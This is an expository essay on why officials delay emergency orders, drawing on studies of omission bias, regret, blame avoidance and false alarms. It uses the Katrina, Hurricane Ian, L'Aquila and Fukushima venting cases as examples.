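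*The omission strategy* argues that researchers have wrongly conflated what people choose for themselves with how they judge the choices of others. The difference affects how omission bias might delay an order. A mayor without the bias could still hold back because residents would judge a death during an evacuation more harshly than a death in the flood. This would be blame avoidance, or choosing what will attract the least blame even when another choice would do more good. Training the mayor to think more clearly about harm would do little to change it.

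### Regret after an earlier bad outcome

Psychologists long believed that people regret actions more than inactions. In 1982, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors who each missed out on $1,200, one by switching shares and the other by deciding not to. A large majority of participants thought the one who switched would feel more regret.

Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, pointed out that the investors had no past. Real decisions usually follow something that has already gone well or badly. They therefore asked Dutch students about two football coaches, one who fielded three new players and one who left the team alone. Both teams lost. Some students read that both teams had won their previous match, some that both had lost it, and some read nothing about it. Three experiments with 390 students gave these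 combined results:

| Previous match | Changing the team brings more regret | Leaving it alone brings more regret |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 91 percent | 9 percent |
| Not mentioned | 78 percent | 22 percent |
| Lost | 31 percent | 69 percent |

Responsibility explained the reversal. When the team had lost its earlier match, students rated the passive coach's responsibility for a new defeat at 5.2 on a seven-point scale, and the active coach's at 3.2. When the team had won its earlier match, they rated the active coach as more responsible. Once Zeelenberg and colleagues accounted for responsibility, the earlier result no longer predicted regret.

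In another experiment, with 100 students, both coaches had lost their previous match, either to amateur teams like their own or to top professional teams. After a defeat by amateurs, 38 of 50 students expected the passive coach to feel more regret. After a defeat by professionals, only 27 of 50 did. Students tended to expect more regret from the passive coach only when the earlier defeat was a sign that something needed to change.

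For emergencies, this predicts that an official who has been through a miss will order the next evacuation sooner, because a second deadly flood after waiting again would be very hard to live with. This holds only if the official thinks the first miss was avoidable. If everyone regards it as a freak event, like a defeat by professionals, the official may be no quicker the next time.

After a false alarm, the same reasoning favors inaction. The earlier bad outcome came from giving an order, so the natural change is to hold back, and a second unnecessary evacuation would bring the most regret. Zeelenberg and colleagues did not test this prediction, since changing course always meant acting in their stories, but it fits the Crescent City officials' reluctance to call another evacuation.

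Neither reaction necessarily improves the decision. The mayor may learn something from one flood about how often sensor readings signal real danger, and that should change the estimate of p. But the flood does not change C or L, so a mayor who orders an evacuation at every reading because the last one was real has overcorrected.

Regret is also less predictable than the football results suggest. In the replication by Jamison and colleagues, participants expected slightly more regret after inaction than after action, even though the story included no earlier bad outcome. But the characters meant to harm someone, and regret over intended harm may differ from regret over an honest mistake.

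Missing a chance to act can make people less willing to act later, an effect psychologists call inaction inertia. *Dealing with missed opportunities* gives the example of people who would book a $1,000 holiday for $900, but decline it if they have already missed the chance to book it for $400. The evidence comes mostly from purchases and similar personal choices. If the effect carries over to emergencies, a mayor who could have evacuated everyone in good order at 2 a.m. might balk at a chaotic evacuation at 5 a.m. that would still save half the town. The missed opportunity is irrelevant by then, because the mayor can only choose between a late evacuation and none.

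### Underestimating exponential growth

An official can weigh harms correctly and still wait too long because of a bad forecast. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series of numbers that grew exponentially. One series runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 and reaches about 22,000 five steps later. Participants guessed far too low, and often two thirds of them gave an answer below a tenth of the correct one. Explaining exponential growth to them did not help, and people with daily experience of growth processes did no better.

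Suppose that cases of a disease have just risen from 500 to 1,000 in three and a half days. Someone who expects a steady rise will add 500 every half-week and predict 3,000 cases in two weeks. If cases keep doubling at the same rate, there will be 16,000. This mistake makes a long delay seem reasonable. In the earlier lockdown example, this person would think that waiting two weeks allows 10 percent of the avoidable loss, when it allows 75 percent.

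Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast (2020) studied the same error during a real epidemic, in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. They surveyed Americans in late March 2020 and found that people perceived the growth of Covid-19 as roughly linear. In two further studies, they instructed some participants to avoid this mistake. Those participants gave higher estimates of the growth and were more supportive of social distancing.

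The newer instructions worked where those in 1975 had failed, perhaps because they were more specific or because the participants cared more about the answer. Lammers and colleagues measured the opinions of the public, who had no epidemiologists to advise them, whereas a health minister usually has a model that does the multiplication. The error could still matter if the minister finds the model's curve hard to believe, or fears that voters will.

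### Judging a decision by its outcome

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge how good a decision was by how it turned out. It differs from hindsight bias, in which people misjudge how likely the outcome had seemed beforehand. Outcome bias can occur even when people know the exact odds.

Baron and Hershey (1988) used medical decisions and gambles to show that outcomes affect how people judge decisions. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8 percent of patients. In some versions the operation succeeded, and in others the man died. Participants knew everything the physician knew, and the decision was the same in each version, but they rated it as better when the man lived. The participants they asked said that outcomes should not count in such ratings.

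People are less likely to judge behaviour by its outcome when they can easily compare cases that differ only in outcome. Baron and Hershey had placed the matching cases far apart in their questionnaire, but Spranca and colleagues placed them next to each other in the tennis and witness stories. Only 9 of 57 students then judged the same behaviour more harshly when the harm occurred, and every student who did so in a story also showed omission bias in that story. A disaster inquiry resembles Baron and Hershey's arrangement, since investigators have only one outcome to examine.

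Outcome bias works against officials who issue emergency orders when the probability of disaster is low, since most such orders turn out to be false alarms. It does not always favour inaction, though, because failing to issue an order before a single disaster can destroy a reputation built on many correct decisions not to act.

How people judge a decision also depends on what they learn about the option not taken. Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, asked participants about a decision to change a production process. Participants who did not know the result, or knew only that things had improved, thought better of changing the process than of leaving it alone. Once they learned that the rejected option would have turned out better still, they thought worse of the change. After an evacuation for a false alarm, everyone learns that staying at home would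 have been fine, but nobody finds out for certain how many people would have died without a lockdown.

### Emergency managers and Hurricane Rita

Few experimenters have tested the people who give emergency orders. Dormady (2022) did so in two experiments, reported in *Informational Determinants of Large-area Hurricane Evacuations*. According to Ohio State University, the participants were 81 emergency managers and other public safety officials, mostly from coastal states, and 227 students for comparison. They all took a test of numeracy, the ability to use probabilities and statistics. They then decided whether, when and where to evacuate a coast as successive hurricane advisories arrived. They were not told that the storm was Hurricane Rita, which struck near the border of Texas and Louisiana in 2005.

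Dormady randomly varied how much forecast information participants saw. Some saw the predicted track and possible alternatives, while others saw much less. Those with the most complete information were more likely to order an early evacuation, and their communities had between 16.6 and 22.8 more hours to evacuate. Because the assignment was random, the information itself very probably caused the difference.

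More numerate managers were almost twice as likely as less numerate ones to give their communities extra time, which came to 8.8 hours. Dormady found that less numerate participants tended to avoid forecast information expressed as probabilities, such as the "cone of uncertainty" that shows where a storm's centre may go. An official who ignores that information may have little to act on until the storm is close.

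The participants also knowingly evacuated far more people than the forecast required. The less numerate officials gave their orders later and evacuated tens of thousands more people unnecessarily than the more numerate officials, whose excess was less than half as large. Difficulty with probabilities might explain this pattern, because officials who cannot tell which areas are in danger may wait for a clearer sign and then order everyone out. Omission bias does not explain it, because it would predict orders that were too small as well as too late.

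However, numeracy was not randomly assigned. Numerate managers may also have had better training or more experience with hurricanes, and either could explain their earlier orders. Dormady also judged the orders against Rita's actual path, a clear standard that nonetheless measures decisions by their outcome rather than by the risk at the time. Some of the areas that participants evacuated "needlessly" may have faced a serious risk two days before landfall, and the wider orders would have looked wise if the storm had turned the other way.

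### How far the results apply to officials

Most of the other participants were students or members of the public. Even researchers interested in officials often use students. Wu, Lindell and Prater, for example, had students play county emergency managers in four hurricane scenarios. Officials may differ from students in ways that affect the result. Some of the students who excused John said that he was not responsible for warning Lendl, but a mayor is responsible for warning the town. Yeung and colleagues found some indication that a person's responsibility in a role changes the size of the bias.

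The participants also risked nothing. Spranca and colleagues paid their first group about $5 an hour regardless of their answers and let them work at their own pace. A mayor who decides at 2 a.m. may lose an election or a lawsuit, and may know the people who die. A questionnaire cannot show whether such pressure would make a person think harder or make the fear of blame much stronger.

Officials seldom decide alone. Engineers and lawyers advise them, neighbouring counties call, and a written plan may already state what to do. Colleagues could correct one person's bias, or each could wait for another to speak first. The experiments on vaccines and tennis players included none of these influences.

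Participants in both experiments also give only one answer and cannot wait an hour and decide again. Refusing a vaccine in a questionnaire is a final choice, but a mayor who has not yet ordered an evacuation can still sincerely say that the decision is only postponed. Dormady's participants could postpone from one advisory to the next, but they faced no real storm or public and had no previous evacuation that had hurt their reputation.

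## What records of evacuations, warnings and elections show

Officials can lose votes, jobs and lawsuits over an emergency order. The standard account of how these risks affect them is *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, in which the political scientist R. Kent Weaver (1986) argued that politicians mainly want to avoid blame for unpopular actions, and care less about claiming credit for popular ones. They behave this way because voters have a "negativity bias", reacting more strongly to losses than to gains. A policy that helps one group as much as it hurts another would therefore tend to lose votes.

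Politicians who think like this keep awkward choices off the agenda, leave decisions to others, look for someone to blame, or act only once others have. The mayor below the dam could lose lead time by not raising evacuation, asking the governor to decide, blaming the engineers, or waiting until the next town down the valley had left.

False alarms and misses both cause losses that voters resent, so Weaver's theory predicts late orders only if the public blames officials too much for false alarms or too little for misses, as omission bias would suggest. Election results are one way to check whether the public does this.

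### How voters respond to disaster spending

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning. They controlled for each county's usual politics and for national swings, so a popular president would not distort the result.

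An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. This was true even of projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so later presidents getting the credit does not fully explain the result.

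Yet preparedness saved far more than it cost. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105 percent fall in disaster damage over the next four years, worth about $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in one election cycle. Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15 per dollar once savings in later cycles are included. They discount those later savings because flood defences wear out and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. The total is an average, and they note that the next project would probably save less because governments tend to do the most urgent ones first. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

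These results support only part of Weaver's theory. Politicians evidently can win votes by claiming credit for relief, but only money paid directly to individuals had this effect. Clearing debris from a whole town won no votes, and the damage itself had no clear effect on the vote for the president's party. If voters rarely punish leaders for a disaster and then reward them for the relief, a miss could harm a politician much less than it harms the public.

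Presidents do not order local evacuations, and most of the disasters in the data were storms and floods that no order could have prevented. Preparedness spending is also an imperfect stand-in for an emergency order. Voters see nothing happen when either one works, but they are much more likely to notice being told to leave home than a grant for a levee.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) present the largest challenge to the idea that voters are short-sighted. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69 percent said the government should put disaster prevention first, while 20 percent chose relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

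People may vote differently from how they answer an interviewer, so Gilens and colleagues also looked for state ballot measures devoted to disaster prevention. Voters approved 82 percent of the 11 that legislatures had put on general election ballots since 1990, compared with 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots. The sample is small, and some of the votes followed a recent disaster.

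Both sets of results can be right, because the survey told respondents what the governor had spent, whereas few real voters know what a president has spent on flood defences in their county. Healy and Malhotra found a hint that publicity matters. In the late 1990s the government gave preparedness grants to 57 communities under a well-publicised programme called Project Impact. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percent better in those communities than elsewhere, though other differences between the places could explain that gap.

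Officials may also misjudge the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, state legislators typically think voters care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves found that citizens think better of a leader who accepts responsibility in a crisis than of one who deflects it. Blame avoidance depends on the blame officials expect, so a mayor could delay an order for fear of angering residents even if most of them would not be angry.

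### Crying wolf

Officials often justify holding back by saying that people who have lived through a false alarm may ignore the next warning. Something like this happened in Carnation, Washington, a town of about 2,000 people below a dam. In July 2020 a crew working on the warning system set it off by mistake, and for more than 40 minutes a siren sounded and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

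Tornadoes provide better data, because American forecasters issue many warnings and about three in four are false alarms. This share, called the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to study tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and injuries were 14 to 32 percent higher.

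Other researchers have asked residents what they did. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) draws on interviews held within a month of a tornado warning. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) uses four surveys with about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of residents of the Japanese island of Kyushu, where flood warnings are frequent. The results conflict, partly because "false alarms" can mean the official false alarm ratio or a resident's own impression of it.

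| Study | Measure of false alarms | Outcome | Where false alarms were higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official ratio | Tornado deaths and injuries | More of both |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official ratio | Reported response to a recent warning | Less protective action |
| Trainor and colleagues | Residents' impression | Reported response to a recent warning | No clear difference |
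| Lim and colleagues | Official ratio | Remembered response to a past warning | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Residents' impression | Remembered response to a past warning | More protective action |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Residents' impression | Evacuation for floods | Less evacuation |

People have little idea of the official false alarm ratio. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, residents put it at 39 percent on average, but the true figure for their counties was about 87 percent. People in counties with more false alarms did not give higher estimates, and the Japanese survey also found no link between the actual and perceived ratios. Part of the reason is that people disagree about what a false alarm is. Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to define the term, and 41 percent described a reasonable forecast that did not come true, while 35 percent described a warning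 that nobody should have given.

This makes the harmful effect of the official ratio hard to explain. Trainor and colleagues found that the odds of taking protective action were about 18 percent lower where the ratio was ten percentage points higher. Residents may have learned to ignore sirens without being able to estimate the ratio, or the counties may differ in some other way that affects both the forecasts and the response. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about their result, and most of the earlier work they reviewed on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods found no crying-wolf effect.

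If false alarms do make people less likely to obey later orders, that adds to the harm of a false alarm and raises the action threshold, which was 5 percent in the dam example. Suppose one resident in twenty would stay home next time because of a false alarm, adding 1 unit of harm in a real flood. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a real flood before people forget the false alarm, the threshold rises only to about 5.5 percent. If a flood is certain in that time, it rises to 9.5 percent. Concern about losing public trust is therefore a better reason for caution about ordering an evacuation in a place with a tornado season than below a dam that may never fail.

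The explanation people receive after a false alarm also seems to matter. In Kyushu, false alarms did less to discourage evacuation among people who had felt relieved or pleased that no flood came. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that officials stop calling a false alarm *karaburi*, a baseball term for a swing and a miss, and call it *suburi*, a practice swing. After eight false alarms in Carnation, the director of the senior centre said its staff understood the evacuation procedure better than before.

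False alarms can hurt officials politically even when the public keeps responding to warnings. In 2026 the authorities in Wellington, New Zealand, ordered evacuations because forecasters expected huge waves. A buoy recorded a wave of about 10 metres, but damage on shore was limited, and critics asked whether the authorities had overreacted. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) describe this case in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings* and point out that a sound precaution can look exactly like an overreaction when little damage follows. They also describe a cyclone that April, when a mayor in the Hawke's Bay region refused to join other councils in declaring an emergency and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations.

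### From correlation to motive

None of these correlations shows why officials give orders late, because Healy and Malhotra studied voters and the tornado researchers studied residents. Even if false alarms make people ignore sirens, a mayor who delays an order may not be thinking about that.

The correlations between relief spending and votes, and between false alarms and tornado deaths, may not be causal. Presidents sent more relief to counties that already supported them. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for past votes, but a president who sends money to a county may also visit it and help it in ways that the spending records leave out. Researchers also cannot tell from county totals whether the people who received the cheques were the ones who changed their votes. Areas where storms are hard to see on radar could have both more false alarms and more tornado deaths, without the false alarms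 causing the deaths.

Records of the orders themselves bear more directly on the question, but they don't show why officials acted. According to NYU Stern's *A Category 5 Decision*, *Trade-offs in a Tempest* examined how Florida's 67 counties responded to eight storms in 2004 and 2005, and raised the possibility that small counties copy larger ones to deflect blame if the decision is wrong, which would be an example of Weaver's bandwagon. But a small county with no meteorologist may copy a large neighbour because the neighbour knows more, and the record of who ordered what and when would look the same in either case.

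A detailed account of a single evacuation can at least show what officials knew when they decided. Two American hurricanes have become standard examples of evacuation orders that came too late.

### New Orleans before Katrina

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana early on Monday, 29 August 2005. By late Friday evening, the National Hurricane Center was forecasting a path close to New Orleans. On Saturday morning it issued a hurricane watch that included the city. That afternoon Mayor Ray Nagin urged residents to leave but did not order them to. That evening the Center's director, Max Mayfield, called Nagin to tell him how dangerous the storm was. Nagin ordered everyone out on Sunday morning, the first mandatory evacuation in the city's history. The levees failed the next day and most of the city flooded. About a thousand people died in Louisiana.

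A US House of Representatives committee concluded in 2006 that the mayor of New Orleans and the governor of Louisiana had adequate warning 56 hours before Hurricane Katrina made landfall, but waited until 19 hours before landfall to order a mandatory evacuation. Someone had noticed the danger and the forecast had reached those in charge, so of the five stages of delay, the authorising stage accounted for most of the lost time.

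On the Saturday, the New Orleans *Times-Picayune* reported that Nagin had asked the city's lawyers whether he could order an evacuation, and that he hesitated because the city might be liable for closing hotels and other businesses. That is close to what Weaver's theory predicts, since the businesses would have known whom to sue. Nagin gave a different explanation months later. According to CNN, he said that if the director of the Hurricane Center had given him a dire warning sooner, "I would have issued it earlier." This may be true, but nobody can now check it, and it moves part of the blame to the forecasters.

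The Friday night forecast for Hurricane Katrina was less certain than it looks in hindsight, because at that range a storm can easily come ashore a hundred miles from where it was forecast. Less than a year before, hundreds of thousands of people had left the New Orleans area ahead of Hurricane Ivan, many sitting in traffic for hours, and the storm came ashore in Alabama. But officials in a large city have to act on forecasts this uncertain because evacuating it takes so long.

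The great majority of New Orleans residents left before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, so the experience of Hurricane Ivan in 2004 did not deter most people from evacuating. Many of those who stayed had no car. A mandatory order on Saturday, instead of Sunday, would have helped them only if the city had also provided buses and drivers, so the late order accounts for some of the deaths but certainly not all.

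Voters re-elected Nagin in May 2006, nine months after the flood, despite the delay. The president's party did worse. Healy and Malhotra note that the Republicans lost heavily in 2006 and 2008 even though the federal government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast. They suggest that early news coverage of the bungled response had already fixed voters' opinions. The Iraq war and a financial crisis also influenced those elections, so the losses do not show how much voters blamed anyone for Katrina.

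### Lee County before Ian

Hurricane Ian struck southwest Florida on Wednesday, 28 September 2022. On Monday, five nearby counties had ordered their most exposed residents to leave. Officials in Lee County, which includes Fort Myers Beach, said that day that they would reassess the next morning, and they issued a mandatory evacuation order on Tuesday. By the following Monday, the sheriff had counted at least 54 deaths in the county, more than half of Florida's total.

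Lee County's written plan had a pre-set trigger, which is a rule fixed in advance that ties an action to an observation. According to *Hurricane Ian* (Dawid, 2022), even a slim chance of a storm surge above six feet should have led the county to evacuate some areas. The *New York Times*, which broke the story, reported that the plan's threshold was a 10 percent chance. It also reported that by Sunday night the Hurricane Center's forecasts gave parts of the Fort Myers area a 10 to 40 percent chance of a surge that high. By those figures, the county reached its threshold more than a day before it ordered an evacuation.

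The county's defenders said the forecast kept changing. Governor Ron DeSantis argued that a storm heading for north Florida is different from a direct hit, and that local officials "sprung into action" as the data changed. The head of FEMA called the storm unpredictable. County commissioner Brian Hamman complained that the national news had focused on Tampa, further north.

These statements fairly describe the most likely path, and the forecast track did shift south between Monday and Tuesday. However, the decision under the plan depended on whether there was a small chance of a very high surge, not on the most likely path, and a hurricane heading for Tampa could still bring such a surge to Fort Myers. The people who wrote the plan had already accepted many false alarms when they set the threshold at 10 percent.

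A weaker criticism was that the forecast made five days before landfall had predicted the location to within five miles. Much of this criticism reflects hindsight bias, because nobody could have known on Monday that the older forecast would prove more accurate than the newer ones.

Waiting overnight for a better forecast made sense only if it left people enough time to leave. The order came on Tuesday morning, a little more than a day before landfall, and dangerous winds arrive well before the centre of a storm. Many survivors told reporters that they would have left sooner if officials had told them to. Hamman replied that residents also had a personal responsibility. Comparing death tolls cannot show how many lives ordering the evacuation a day earlier would have saved, because the storm hit Lee County harder than its neighbours.

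Blame avoidance is a weaker explanation than it might seem for Lee County's delay in ordering a hurricane evacuation. Officials who cared only about blame would have ordered one on Monday, as five neighbouring counties did, because nobody would have singled them out for a shared false alarm. By waiting alone, Lee County exposed itself to comparison with those neighbours. Holdeman, a former emergency manager in Washington State, makes this point in *Did Lee County, Fla., Delay Hurricane Evacuation Order?* and says he would rather be hanged for something he did than for something he failed to do. Lee County's officials may have been too confident that the storm would go north.

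### The L'Aquila trial

Blame can also make officials and their advisers quicker to raise the alarm. The best-known example comes from L'Aquila, in central Italy, where small tremors had worried people for months in early 2009. A laboratory technician was predicting a large earthquake from radon measurements, and after one prediction failed, the authorities reported him for spreading alarm. On 31 March, shortly before the national commission on major risks met in the city, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television reporter that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. Seismologists do not accept that small tremors make a large one less likely. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

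In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution argued that they had assessed the risk carelessly and reassured the public, and that some residents who would normally have gone outside after a tremor had stayed in bed as a result. Many newspapers abroad wrongly reported that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later.

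The courts did not convict anyone for failing to order an evacuation. Even De Bernardinis was punished for something he had said, as one would expect from omission bias. But between 2012 and 2014, an Italian adviser could reasonably conclude that failing to warn of a disaster might lead to prison, while a false alarm would cause embarrassment at worst.

After the first L'Aquila verdict, some advisers withdrew and others became more willing to warn. The head of the risk commission resigned the next day, saying that its members could not work under such conditions. At the end of January 2013, after tremors in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany, seismologists told the civil protection agency that more shocks were possible, and local mayors urged people to leave their homes. Thousands spent the winter night outdoors, and no large earthquake came. The mayors may have judged the risk correctly, since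 an earthquake had shaken the area a few days earlier, but Italian commentators immediately blamed the evacuation on the L'Aquila verdict.

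## The Fukushima Unit 1 venting delay

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, lost power to its Unit 1 reactor on the afternoon of 11 March 2011. It then took almost 23 hours to release the pressure that built up inside. Politicians suspected the company was hesitating. The delay is much better documented than most, because the cabinet, the parliament, a private foundation and TEPCO each set up an investigation. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a comparison of the four, found that each sponsor suspected the other inquiries of bias, but the four reports largely agreed on the main problems.

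A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. Unless cooling water carries this heat away, the water in the reactor boils off and the fuel melts. Steam and gas escape into the containment, a strong shell around the reactor, and the pressure there rises. Venting means opening valves on a pipe from the containment to a tall chimney to release some radioactive steam before the containment bursts. When possible, workers first pass the steam through a pool of water, which traps some of the radioactive material. Nobody in Japan had vented a reactor before the Fukushima accident.

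### The isolation condenser

The earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m., and Unit 1 shut down automatically. At about 3:37 p.m. a tsunami flooded the plant's generators and batteries, and the control room lost its lights, instruments and controls.

Unit 1 had an emergency cooling device called an isolation condenser, which turns steam from the reactor back into water and returns it. It works only while its valves are open. The US National Research Council explained in *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014) that the control circuit closes the valves when it loses power, as it would if a pipe broke. By cutting the power, the tsunami had most likely stopped the cooling, but the operators had no working indicators that would have shown this.

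The first clear warning came at 5:15 p.m. in the site's emergency headquarters, a separate building from the control room. According to Kobayashi's *The Logistics of Responding to a Nuclear Emergency*, an engineer announced over a microphone that, without more water, the level in Unit 1 would fall to the top of the fuel within an hour. The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, later told investigators that he had not heard this. He was one of 27 managers at a round table where every team was competing for the microphone, and the forecast came among announcements about matters such as hiring buses.

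Meanwhile the operators sent people to check the condenser, but they turned back at 5:50 p.m. because of high radiation. When some power returned, indicator lights showed that valves were closed. At 6:18 p.m. the operators opened two of them, saw steam coming out, and told headquarters that the condenser was working. The steam soon stopped. Fearing that the condenser had run out of water, the operators closed one valve again at 6:25 p.m. but did not tell headquarters. By about 6:30 p.m. they were convinced that the condenser had failed. Yoshida and his staff did not fully understand this until 11:50 p.m.

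Headquarters had some grounds for its mistake. It had a report of steam, and at 9:19 p.m. a gauge, which was probably wrong, showed the water 20 centimetres above the fuel. The mistake also affected how staff treated requests for help. The operators had asked for batteries to open the reactor's relief valves, because a low-pressure pump could not force water in until the reactor's pressure fell. The person who took the request did not realise it was urgent, and headquarters did not act on it for several hours.

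TEPCO argued in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) that the misunderstanding probably changed nothing, because at 5:12 p.m. Yoshida had ordered staff to look for other ways of getting water into the reactor. This may be right about the fuel. TEPCO later estimated that fuel damage began at about 6:50 p.m., only 20 minutes after the operators had worked out that the condenser was not running. When Unit 3 needed batteries two days later and everyone knew it was urgent, workers still took almost two hours to collect them from cars and another hour to connect them.

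But the argument is weaker for venting. Yoshida ordered preparations within 16 minutes of getting a pressure reading that showed the danger. If he had known at 6:30 p.m. what the operators knew, he could have given that order up to five hours earlier, when radiation in the building was lower.

### From the pressure reading to the open valve

At 11:50 p.m. staff connected the pressure gauge to a small generator brought in for lighting. The gauge showed about 600 kilopascals inside the containment, well above the design pressure of 430. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Investigation Report* (2011) is the source for most of the times below.

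Yoshida ordered preparations for venting at 12:06 a.m. on 12 March. TEPCO's president, who was stranded on a business trip, approved by telephone between 1:00 and 1:30 a.m. At about 1:30 the company asked Prime Minister Naoto Kan, the industry minister Banri Kaieda and the nuclear regulator for permission, and by its own account received it. The venting was to follow a press conference, which took place soon after 3 a.m. Until 2:55 a.m. staff at the site were also unsure whether Unit 2 was in greater danger. Yoshida then put Unit 1 first because of a report that Unit 2's cooling was still running.

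For the next six hours staff measured radiation, planned a route to the valves and collected masks, air tanks and fireproof suits, while nearby residents evacuated. Kaieda formally ordered the company to vent at 6:50 a.m. Kan landed by helicopter at 7:11 and left at 8:04. At 8:03 Yoshida told the crews to start at about 9 a.m., and at about 9:03 staff confirmed that the residents of Okuma, the town to the south, had left.

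The first two workers went in at 9:04 a.m. and opened one valve by hand. The second pair turned back because they might have exceeded the dose limit of 100 millisieverts. The remaining valve needed compressed air, so between 10:17 and 10:24 the control room tried three times to open it with the air left in the line. Radiation at the plant gate rose at 10:40, and headquarters thought the venting had worked, but by 11:15 the level had dropped again. Workers then had to find a portable compressor and an adapter to connect it. They started it at about 2 p.m., and the containment pressure fell at about 2:30, about an hour before the reactor building exploded at 3:36.

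| Interval | What people were doing | Main stage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:37 p.m. to 11:50 p.m. | Working out whether Unit 1 had any cooling | Interpreting | 8 h 13 min |
| 11:50 p.m. to 12:06 a.m. | Yoshida decides to prepare | Authorising | 16 min |
| 12:06 to 1:30 a.m. | Company and government approve | Authorising | 1 h 24 min |
| 1:30 to about 3 a.m. | Waiting for the announcement | Authorising | About 1 h 30 min |
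| About 3 to 9:04 a.m. | Crews prepare and neighbours leave | Carrying out, possibly some authorising | About 6 h |
| 9:04 a.m. to 2:30 p.m. | Trying to open the valves | Carrying out | 5 h 26 min |

The stages overlapped, so not all the time spent on approvals was lost. Operators began studying drawings and procedures around midnight and continued while executives sought approval. The first interval also includes failures to pass information to headquarters, which learned about the condenser more than five hours after the control room did.

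### Why politicians suspected hesitation

The ministers handling the crisis knew very little about the plant. *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, by the cabinet's Investigation Committee (2012), describes them meeting in the basement of the Prime Minister's Office, where mobile phones did not work. TEPCO had sent a senior executive, Ichiro Takekuro, to advise them, but according to the company his main source of information was the television in the room. The ministers knew that the reactor needed venting and that hours were passing, but they could not tell whether TEPCO was unwilling or unable to open the valves.

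Kan decided at about 2 a.m. to visit the plant and speak to Yoshida himself. His chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, warned him that going might bring political criticism. Kan replied that somebody had to go, because so little information was reaching them.

The investigators disagree about what the ministers had heard. TEPCO says the government approved the venting at about 1:30 a.m. The parliament's commission, known as NAIIC, found no confirmation that the decision had reached either the Prime Minister's Office or senior officials at the industry ministry. In *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), it blamed the regulator for failing to pass on information and TEPCO's head office for having so little to provide. But it also found that everyone involved understood the need to vent, so even on NAIIC's account, ministers were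 not holding the company back by refusing permission.

### How much reluctance can explain

TEPCO's 2012 report denies any hesitation or intentional delay. The company had a motive to deny it because it faced lawsuits, and some of its own engineers regarded the report as an excuse. But investigators with no stake in TEPCO's reputation also found serious physical obstacles. NAIIC called the venting work extremely difficult. Workers had only flashlights, radiation was rising quickly, and sections of the diagrams in the accident manual were missing. NAIIC attributed this lack of preparation to the company's organisation and training.

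The National Research Council describes similar problems. The written procedures relied on moving the valves by remote control, so operators had to work out which valves they could turn by hand and where those valves were. They rehearsed to shorten their time inside. Managers would not let younger volunteers take the risk, so three pairs of senior staff were to do the work in turn. Two of the pairs had to turn back. The Council drew heavily on the reports of TEPCO and the cabinet's committee, so its agreement with them is not fully independent evidence.

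Reluctance could account for at most about nine hours of the delay in venting Unit 1. The pressure fell 14 hours and 24 minutes after Yoshida's first order, and workers spent the last 5 hours and 26 minutes trying to open the valves. Reluctance could have caused the whole nine hours only if the crews could have gone in immediately, but they had no procedure, protective equipment or route. The approvals and the announcement took about three hours, during which preparations continued. The cause of the delay is least certain between 3 a.m. and 9 a.m., because the investigations do not establish when the crews were ready.

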